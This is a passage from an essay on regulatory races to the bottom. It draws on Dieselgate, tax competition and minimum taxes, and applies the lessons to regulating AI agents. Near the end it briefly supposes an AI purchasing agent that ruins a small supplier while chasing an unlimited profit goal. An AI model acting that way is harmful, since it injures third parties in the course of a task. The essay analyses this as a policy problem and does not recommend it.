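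Further tests found that virtually all diesel vehicles from all manufacturers, not just Volkswagen, emitted too much on the road, according to the ICCT (2025). The manufacturers didn't necessarily all cheat, because the official test was easy enough to pass without special software. But Fiat Chrysler's American company pleaded guilty in 2022 to a criminal conspiracy over diesel emissions. In October 2025, Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and a unit of Stellantis went on trial in London over claims from about 1.6 million British car owners. All five denied using illegal software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carmakers Face UK Trial a Decade After Dieselgate Scandal* (2025).

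It is hard to say whether Volkswagen's gains forced rivals to follow. They may have copied Volkswagen, or reached the same solution because they faced the same rules and costs. Either way, a customer who wanted a diesel that was clean on the road would have had few to choose from.

Other people bore much of the harm. *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, estimates that suspect diesel cars from many manufacturers have caused 124,000 premature deaths so far and will cause another 81,000. Many of these cars are still in use. The ICCT found that most European diesels built before 2018, when regulators there began testing emissions on the road, still pollute heavily.

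### Why some races stalled

Famous cases can't give a base rate for how often defection benefits the defector. People write about Volkswagen because the scandal was large, while a norm that companies kept for decades attracts little attention. Some successful cheats may also remain undiscovered. Carruthers and Lamoreaux's survey, which found races to be rare, is a better guide to frequency, but it covers competition between governments. The four cases are more useful for identifying why defection benefited defectors or stopped benefiting them.

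Customers restrain a defector only if they can see the defection and it hurts them. Companies could see every tax cut, and they moved their profits in response. Volkswagen's drivers couldn't see their cars' emissions, but most of the harm fell on other people, so they might have bought the same cars even if they had known. Similarly, the manufacturer's customers can test its valves but can't see how its purchasing agent treated suppliers.

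Strict rules in one market can raise standards elsewhere if companies can't afford to lose that market and making a separate product for the others is expensive. Strict AI rules could raise developers' standards in this way, because training a second model is expensive. They would restrain deployers much less, because a manufacturer can tell its European agent when to stop and leave that instruction out everywhere else.

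The delay before penalties also differed. A shipowner starts losing money the day inspectors detain the ship, whereas Volkswagen sold cars in the United States for six years before the penalties began. When an AI purchasing agent ruins a small supplier, the delay is closer to Volkswagen's.

The minimum tax instead takes away what a country gains from undercutting the others. Nobody has to prove that Guernsey did anything wrong or wait for harm to appear, and Guernsey can't escape by refusing to take part. A similar rule for AI agents would have to take away the extra profit from an unlimited goal. That would be much harder, because a tax authority can use a company's accounts to calculate the tax rate it paid, but the manufacturer's accounts don't show how much it would have earned if its agent had stopped at 5%.
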